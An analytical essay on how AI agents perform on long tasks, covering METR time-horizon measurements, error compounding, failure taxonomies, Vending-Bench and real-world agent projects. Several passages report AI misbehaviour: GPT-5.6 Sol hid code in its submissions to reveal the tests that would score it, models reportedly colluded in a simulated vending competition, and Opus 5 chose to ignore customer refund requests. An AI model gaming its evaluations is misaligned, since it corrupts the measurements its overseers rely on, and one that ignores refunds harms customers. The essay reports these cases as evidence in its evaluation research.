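DeepSeek's example of an "aha moment" illustrates the problem. While solving an equation with nested square roots, R1-Zero squares both sides twice, writes that it should re-evaluate its work, and then starts repeating the same steps. It may have found an error later.

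Written text can affect what a model does next, as it did when Hanna and Corrado supplied correct partial sums. The checklist that Gemini-2.5-pro wrote and acted on is closer to a plan. But the scaffold showed the model the list at every step and made it judge which items were complete. The extra thinking may have helped as much as the plan, because success also rose when the model had more tokens to think with at each step.

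In about 40% of its successful runs, the agent that learned from milestone rewards did not complete every milestone on its teacher's list. Some tasks have more than one solution, so success is poor evidence that an agent followed a particular plan.

A better test would be to replace one step of a written plan with an equally sensible alternative, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the agent's actions follow the new version. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar with their controllers. They changed the subgoal inside the network, and the agent went somewhere else. None of these studies ran this test on a plan that the agent had written itself. Running it on the same model before and after reward training would also show whether reward teaches the model to follow its plans or only to write more of them.

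## How agents' success falls as tasks grow longer

Most of the evidence on long tasks is about whether agents finish them, because that is easier to record than whether agents follow their own plans. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and judges a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that in METR's early results, the best models of the time completed nearly all tasks that took people under four minutes, but less than 10% of those that took over four hours.

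### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon as a measure, set at a 50% success rate. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people between about a second and more than 20 hours, and a program scores the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

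1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. METR runs the model in a scaffold and has it attempt each task about six times. Each attempt passes or fails.
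3. METR fits a curve that relates the probability of success to task length.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the lengths at which the curve passes through those probabilities.

In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that amounts to

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, $h$ is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is roughly 0.6. The curve then gives about 60% success on six-hour tasks and 40% on 24-hour tasks. Because success falls so gradually, this agent would still fail about a quarter of two-hour tasks.

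The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From minutes to more than a working day

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
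| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first five rows come from METR (2026), which re-measured older models on the new suite. They aren't fully comparable with the row for Opus 4.6, because in March 2026 METR removed a mistaken penalty on $\beta^2$ that had made every fitted curve slightly too flat. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

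When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that the suite couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR's next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and evaluates public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that are much longer and more open-ended than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgement. The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful.

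METR's estimate of how fast horizons grow depends on the starting year and the suite:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The newer suite gives faster growth partly because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR did not re-measure the oldest models, so the 2019 row combines the two suites. Extrapolations one year ahead can differ almost fivefold depending on the doubling time.

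The shorter doubling times may also exaggerate how much agents improved. Fithian (2026) refitted the results in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o's horizon was about 5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about 60, so models passed through this easier range early in the period of fastest measured growth.

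### When errors accumulate

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. This can happen because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of success is 80% for a task of about 22 steps, 50% for about 69 steps, and 37% ($0.99^{100}$) for 100 steps. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rates, and raises its chance of completing 100 steps to 90%.

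The calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent. An agent that notices and repairs half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% and completes 100 steps 61% of the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that uses human time in place of steps. An agent has the same risk of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, so its probability of success is

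$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, which acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete 25% of two-hour tasks. Setting $S$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $0.32\,T_{50}$, and setting it to 0.99 gives about $T_{50}/69$.

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. From that, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. At 27 minutes, the formula predicts failure on about 6% of tasks, but Opus 4.5 failed on 20%.

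Ord has since given up the assumption of constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, adopts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds an exponent $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

When $k$ is 1, the risk per minute is constant. When $k$ is below 1, the risk is highest at the start and then declines. Hamilton found values clearly below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for the people METR tested. These values give the following success rates:

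| Task length | Constant risk ($k = 1$) | Agents ($k = 0.6$) | People ($k = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If people and agents had the same 50% horizon, people would thus do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. But METR's human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, which makes the human value of $k$ less reliable.

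OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline, with agents completing an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, doubling the task length would have reduced the success rate from 46% to 21%.

With $k = 0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too long. Ord expected this model to have an unusually low $k$ and was puzzled that the estimate was ordinary. He suggests noise as a possible reason. METR's method probably contributes too, because the 27 minutes came from one of the curves that the penalty had flattened.

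A few failures on very short tasks can also flatten the curve. METR changed every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the agent's record but made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Constant risk predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours from the original results and 2.9 hours from the altered ones, so much of the discrepancy comes from failures that have little to do with length.

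### Risk per minute, or tasks that are out of reach

It's doubtful that the risk of failure really declines during a task. METR records only whether each attempt succeeded, so its curves compare success rates on tasks of different lengths and can't show when an agent went wrong.

A constant risk of failure implies that tasks of similar length have similar odds of success. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is close to GPT-5's horizon on the original suite, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Most of the failures therefore depend on the particular task rather than on bad luck during an attempt.

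Such differences between tasks can make the risk appear to decline even if it's constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 73% of half-hour tasks. If the risk were constant across the whole set, that rate would imply 29% success at two hours, but the agent completes 47% because it still does well on the easier half. Agents may fail longer tasks mainly because those tasks are more likely to include something they can't do, rather than because there are more chances to make a mistake.

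This uncertainty is a serious problem for uses that need very high reliability. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which is right. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. Even METR's 80% horizon isn't measured independently. It comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so better performance on the hardest tasks can lower it.

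### Few long tasks and few timed people

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those 31. None takes over 30 hours. The shortage used to be among shorter tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' time horizons fell in 2025.

With so few tasks, a handful can change a result. When METR left out the tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

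The task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80% of individual human completion times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimated times are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest probably include many overestimates, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. A rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours 38 minutes.

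METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which has the opposite effect of making horizons look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. None of the variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%, although ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

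Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the unrealistic tasks and the small, biased sample of people leave the graph with almost no substantial meaning. This seems too strong. The measured horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and two- or threefold errors can't account for that. Errors of that size do make it pointless to rank two models whose horizons differ by 20%. Witkin's point about realism also limits which tasks the growth applies to, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that agents can complete.

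Cheating can affect the result more than any of these problems. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the agent hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. The 50% horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
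|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If cheating counts as failure, the figure measures how often the agent solved the task as intended, but an agent that cheated might have been able to solve it legitimately. Excluding attempts that involved cheating avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

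### Different meanings of "long"

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, point out that researchers use "long-horizon", "long-context" and "long-term memory" almost interchangeably, although they mean different things. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. Context length is how much text a model can take into account at once. Long-term memory means that a system can still use information from earlier steps or sessions, whether it keeps that information in its context, an external store or its weights.

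The number of steps in a task is distinct from the amount of context an agent needs and from how long it remembers information. An agent repairing a large program may take hundreds of steps with a short context if its scaffold keeps replacing old output with a summary. Answering one question about a whole book may take a long context but only one step. A shopping assistant that remembers someone's shoe size for a year has long-term memory, even if it never does a long task.

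Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study that separates the effect of context length from that of the task itself. Web agents succeeded 40% to 50% of the time on short versions of their tasks, but less than 10% of the time when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions, even though the information they needed was still in the context.

METR's time horizon is a different measure again, because it is based on human hours rather than the number of decisions. A programmer may spend an hour looking for one faulty line, or make sixty small changes in the same hour, each depending on the last. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between success and a job's price,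 even though price should roughly follow the hours involved.

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But an agent that solves each problem with 99% probability still has almost no chance of solving all thousand, so a fall in success with length doesn't show that the steps depend on one another.

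### Why a long horizon doesn't show planning

A long time horizon can come from cached behaviour as well as from planning, so it doesn't by itself show that an agent plans. For example, better stored responses could cut an agent's error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, letting it do tasks ten times as long. Across successive models, Hamilton's $k$ stayed near 0.6 while the risk of failure fell at every task length. If newer agents had improved mainly by planning further ahead, one might expect most of the improvement on long tasks and a change in $k$. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, though, since planning could also reduce errors on short tasks.

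An agent can also succeed at METR's tasks without much foresight. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. An agent can make a lot of progress by trying the next plausible fix, running the program and remembering what failed. Very few of the tasks punish mistakes, as METR acknowledged in its original paper, so the agent can usually recover from a bad choice, unlike a Sokoban player, who often can't.

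A better test of planning would use pairs of tasks that take people equally long and need about the same number of actions. In the first task, the agent could easily undo a poor early choice, while in the second it could not, and the harm would appear only hours later. An agent that works by trial and error should do much worse on the second task, but one that looks far enough ahead should do almost as well on both.

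A short horizon is equally poor evidence that an agent doesn't plan. An agent can compare its options carefully before every step and still fail because it carries out the steps unreliably.

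## Why agents fail on long tasks

An agent that fails a long task may have chosen a bad plan, made mistakes in carrying out a good one, lost information it needed, or drifted from the task. All four failures get the same pass-or-fail score. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by removing one in advance or by reading records of failed attempts and labelling what went wrong.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

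*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests how well language models execute a task when they don't have to plan it. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then receives one word per turn. It has to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the result. If "apple" stands for 40 and "chair" for −15, the right answers after those two words are 40 and 25. The model is given both the plan, as a sequence of words, and the knowledge it needs, as a dictionary, so it only has to execute.

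In the first experiment, seven open models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Five of them were almost always right on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would give the same result, but the error rate rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so an old mistake in the total didn't count against later turns. The rise could have come from the length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

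Even when the history contained no errors, the models in the first experiment were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. This decline was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But accuracy also fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Because they inserted the errors themselves, the experiment is strong evidence that errors cause further errors, at least in this task.

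Models prompted to write out a chain of thought still became less accurate as the share of errors in their history rose. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not, and were equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have led them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the models approach each turn afresh. Models without this training did better when the scaffold showed them only the most recent turns. This suits a running total, where old turns are hardly needed, but in a programming task it could delete an instruction that still applies.

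Sinha and colleagues also sent many words at once and looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words. With reasoning, the differences between models were large:

| Model | Steps completed in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
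| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4's about one in 1,900. Both models would score almost perfectly on a test of single steps.

It is less clear how often self-conditioning ruins real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may also do this because it cannot find a better option.

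### The dispute over puzzles

Researchers at Apple had interpreted failures on long, simple tasks differently, concluding that the reasoning of the models they tested had a fundamental limit. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models solved small versions of several puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models also used fewer tokens instead of more.

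Critics replied that the models had too little space to write out their answers. The revised version of one reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), concedes that most models failed well before they reached their output limits. It estimates ten tokens per move, so the eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. The reply now argues that the models chose to cut their answers short, and notes that they could write a compact program that generates the moves.

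*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested models on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens. No model used up the budget, so the paper concludes that token limits weren't the main cause of failure. For puzzles of this size, this answers the original objection that models failed because they ran out of tokens, though a model could still stop early without reaching the limit.

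The critics were right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their human agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle has a solution only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most $2k-1$, where $k$ is the boat's capacity. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across, but Apple's team had also tested the models on larger, impossible versions. The team replied in its revised paper that performance had already collapsed on smaller ones. This seems a fair defence of the overall finding, but failures on the impossible versions still don't measure the models' ability.

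Apple's most informative experiment gave the models the solution algorithm. They still failed at about the same puzzle sizes, both on the Tower of Hanoi and on Checker Jumping, which is probably less familiar to them. Apple's team saw this as further evidence of a failure to reason. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models already knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. Their explanation fits this experiment better, because supplying a method should have helped if the models lacked one. But a model given the algorithm still has to keep track of the disks and work out which instruction applies next, so the experiment doesn't isolate execution as cleanly as the running-total task does.

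The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a standard recipe solves it without comparing alternatives. River Crossing is somewhat better because a boatload that is allowed now can leave the wrong people together later. GPT-5 performed 2,176 additions, more than the 2,047 moves needed for an 11-disk Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that a 2025 model could execute that many simple steps. It doesn't show that GPT-5 could solve the puzzle, because a model can add numbers in any order but has to make the moves in sequence.

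### Choosing whatever looks best now

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that planning itself is the problem. In their view, step-by-step reasoning amounts to short-sighted choice. In each state $s$, the model takes the action that looks best by an immediate score $\hat u$:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat u(s,a)$$

They prove that whenever such a score prefers one action to another, there is some environment where following the score earns nothing, although another policy could earn an arbitrarily large reward. The preferred action only has to lead to a dead end, as the left corridor does once a wall blocks it. Beam search, which keeps several partial routes at once, can fail in the same way if it ranks them by the same scores, because it may discard the good route after the first step. In some of these environments, an agent can act optimally by correctly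 simulating just one step ahead.

These are worst-case results about a fixed score. If the score equalled the true long-run value of each action, always taking the highest-scoring action would be optimal. The proofs also assume that a chain of thought works this way, which is doubtful because a model can use its chain of thought to write out where two options lead before choosing between them.

In the experiments, an agent answered questions by following links through a graph of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that always contained a route to the answer, and varied only how it chose its links. They also built traps, first links that look relevant but lead away from the answer.

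| How the agent chooses | Takes the trap first | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error | Accuracy on CWQ questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Short simulations | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The last column averages results across four language models in two agent frameworks. When the researchers forced the agents to take a correct first link, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced them to take the trap, every method failed. This is good evidence that the first choice caused most of the difference between the methods.

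FLARE, a proposed remedy, adds an explicit planner to the agent's scaffold. A language model proposes a few actions, and the planner simulates routes starting with each one, three steps deep by default. The model then compares whole routes, and the planner uses the results to update the value of each route's first action. The agent takes only the best first action, then plans again from its new position. In five of six comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with FLARE outperformed GPT-4o choosing one step at a time. A planner in the scaffold can make up for a weaker model if it can simulate what each action will do. This is easy on a graph, but an agent that emails a supplier can only guess at the reply.

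In ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks through text commands, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a policy trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without an external planner. This undermines the claim that long tasks require explicit search. The trained policy may have learned to compare where different actions would lead, or just to make better first choices. The graph experiments also used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which lack the long reasoning that reinforcement learning later produced, so newer models may not be as short-sighted.

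### Labelling what went wrong

Researchers can also classify agents' failures, as Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's unnecessary actions didn't count. They lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining separate tasks, and tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, an operating system's command line, databases and a simulated two-armed robot.

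Success usually fell sharply at some point instead of declining steadily. Web agents began failing when tasks became only slightly longer, while command-line and database agents kept moderate success rates as tasks grew further. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. If the second length had only doubled the work, and each half had the same independent chance of failure, the agent would have succeeded about 86% of the time. The scaffold probably explains part of the drop, because the agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator ran it and could not correct mistakes during the run.

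A language model then judged the cause of each failure, using seven categories:

- environment: something changes unexpectedly, or the agent doesn't notice a change;
- instruction: the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it;
- planning error: the agent picks the wrong steps or puts them in the wrong order;
- false assumption: the agent relies on something that it hasn't checked;
- history error accumulation: later steps build on an early mistake;
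- memory limitation: the agent no longer has information that it saw earlier;
- catastrophic forgetting: an earlier constraint is still in the context, but the agent ignores it.

The judge attributed 94.9% of failures on robot tasks to planning errors, compared with 79.3% for databases, 74.9% for websites and 36.7% for the command line. A high share was almost inevitable for the robot tasks, because the agent only writes a plan and has few other ways to fail.

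The figures from Wang, Bai and colleagues support their conclusion that planning errors are a dominant problem, but not their conclusion that catastrophic forgetting is one too. For GPT-5-mini, memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together made up 20.8% of failures. Memory limitation alone made up 18.3%, so forgetting accounted for at most 2.5%. The same subtraction for Claude gives at most 4.4%.

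The labels are only moderately reliable. Two experts labelled the same 40 failures and agreed with a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge agreed with one expert at 0.84, also on 40 failures. That is higher than the agreement between the experts, so the judge may have reproduced one person's way of applying the categories. A sample of 40 out of 1,995 failures is also too small to show much about the reliability of rare labels.

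Part of the difficulty is that some failures could fit several categories. The paper prints one database failure twice, apparently to illustrate two different categories. The user had asked for several statistics about schools, and the agent produced only one. This might be a planning error, a misread instruction or a lapse of memory, and we can't tell which from the record of its actions. The judge almost never chose "history error accumulation", although Sinha and colleagues thought that between a fifth and a half of failures on other benchmarks looked like mistakes causing more mistakes. The benchmarks differ, but such a large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how people define the categories.

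None of the seven categories covers an agent that loses track of its goal. In one published record, a command-line agent working on a list of file sizes switches to counting the files in a system directory and gives that number, 162, as its final answer. This looks like goal drift, but something in a shared prompt may have triggered it, because the same irrelevant task appears in several of the records.

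### A simulated year in business

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, tests agents on a much longer task. In the second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the agent sees only 69,000 tokens at a time. The scaffold trims older material and provides tools for notes and reminders.

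Scores for running a simulated vending business have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives \$3,591 for GPT-5.2, \$5,478 for Gemini 3 and \$8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported \$11,182 for Claude Opus 5. The article seems to link that figure to a contest between several models, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* says GPT-5.6 Sol won the contest, so the figure may come from the single-agent test. Andon Labs estimates, by calculation and not from human play, that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000.

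An average over five runs can hide occasional failures. A mean of \$8,000 could come from five similar years, which would suggest a mediocre strategy, or from four years at \$10,000 and one that ended with nothing, which would suggest that the agent sometimes fails completely. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson found large differences between runs of the same model. Even models that usually made a profit had runs that collapsed after the model forgot orders or misread delivery dates. These collapses didn't clearly coincide with the context filling up, which is evidence against lost memory as the main cause.

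The newest results suggest that an agent may also end with a low balance because it mispredicts how customers will react. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive version even though it refunded customers \$655 over six runs, compared with \$8.54 for Opus 5. In one of these runs, Opus 5 decided to ignore refund requests because this saved money and tokens and it saw no clear penalty. It had kept track of its goal and considered the consequences, so if the decision reduced its sales, the error was in its prediction of what customers would do.

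### Comparing the diagnoses

Simple execution errors are the cause of failure that declines most clearly as models improve. Larger models keep an accurate running total for longer and handle long contexts better. Size alone doesn't eliminate self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when earlier ones are in the context, but training models to reason eliminated it in the one model family that Sinha and colleagues tested.

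Memory failures depend on both the model and the scaffold. In the study by Wang, Bai and colleagues, memory failures made up 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. It isn't certain which models these are, because one caption lists the same counts under two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Trimming the context can remove old mistakes, which helps, but it can also remove instructions the agent still needs, so a scaffold that improves performance on one kind of task may reduce it on another.

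Agents chose their next steps badly in both the graph experiments and the labelled failures, but in somewhat different ways. In the graph experiments, they chose a first step that looked good but led nowhere, and a planner in the scaffold helped with this. In many of the labelled failures, they left out a step or did things in the wrong order. Some agents, such as the simulated robot, can't revise their plans, so a single planning mistake may ruin the task.

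The studies used different tasks and models, so their results can't be combined to estimate what share of failures each cause accounts for. Estimating that would require running the same agent on the same set of long tasks under several conditions: with a correct plan, with its earlier mistakes removed from the record, with the relevant facts kept in view, and with the goal restated at every step. The improvement in each condition would measure how much that cause matters. The improvements might add up to more than the original failure rate, because a failure with two necessary causes disappears when either one is removed.

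## Long-running agents in actual use

Developers now give agents projects longer than any task in METR's suite. Because the developers choose the projects, help the agents and decide what to publish, their records are weaker evidence about causes than a controlled test. But the records cover days of real work that the benchmarks leave out.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

The most striking success is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Jarred Sumner, Bun's co-founder, described the port in July 2026. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude models rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig, with Sumner as the only supervising engineer. The project took 11 days and used about 50 workflows, which are automated routines that start agents and pass work between them.

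The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes some stages of the rewrite. Sumner barred the agents from running slow commands, including Rust's own build tool. After that they made progress, but too slowly for him, so he split the job into four parts and assigned 16 agents to each. The 64 agents finished the rewrite in about two days, with every change reviewed twice for faults. The new code didn't compile, and fixing about 1,600 errors took roughly another 12 hours.

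The rewrite averages about 8,400 lines per agent, so no single agent had to follow a plan across half a million lines. Much of the port looks like many shorter tasks done in parallel, although the translated pieces also had to work together. The work was also unusually easy to check, because the old program defined what the new one should do. Bun's test suite contains a million assertions, which are automatic checks that work whatever language the program is written in. Such tests let agents find many mistakes by running the code instead of foreseeing them.

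Sumner also steered the agents heavily. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he says he spent most of the 11 days reading their output for bugs and having Claude change the workflows to fix them. The port is therefore evidence of what 64 agents can do with an expert's help, but it doesn't show how far they would have got without him.

Sumner began the port as an experiment with a new model and didn't expect it to work. He would have had much less reason to write about it if it had failed. He also works for Anthropic, which sells the model. *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* adds that individual developers at the company migrated ten code packages in a month. That figure would be more informative if we also knew how many migrations developers tried and abandoned.

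Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation. He searched the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that Anthropic was already shipping the new version of Bun in July. This is good evidence that the port produced a working program, but it gives little indication of how many new bugs the program has or how long a team would have needed without agents.

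### How often people step in

OpenAI's records of its own research are more useful for judging ordinary performance, because they cover many tasks rather than one chosen project. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need to do them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* concludes that the system is more like a layer of parallel workers around human researchers than an independent scientist.

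OpenAI concludes that agents still need significant steering, especially on complex tasks, and this seems the more natural explanation for why researchers intervene. But researchers may also intervene when the agent doesn't need help, either to change the request or because they interrupt an agent that would soon have found its own mistake. OpenAI could measure how much interventions help by leaving a random half of the tasks alone and comparing the results.

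The same report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. The analysis sorts output by type of research work, and its planning category appears to cover decisions about what to work on. An agent that compares three ways of fixing a bug would probably be counted as writing code. The finding is evidence that people still set the direction of research, but it provides almost no evidence about how agents choose their actions.

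In November, OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeeded without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

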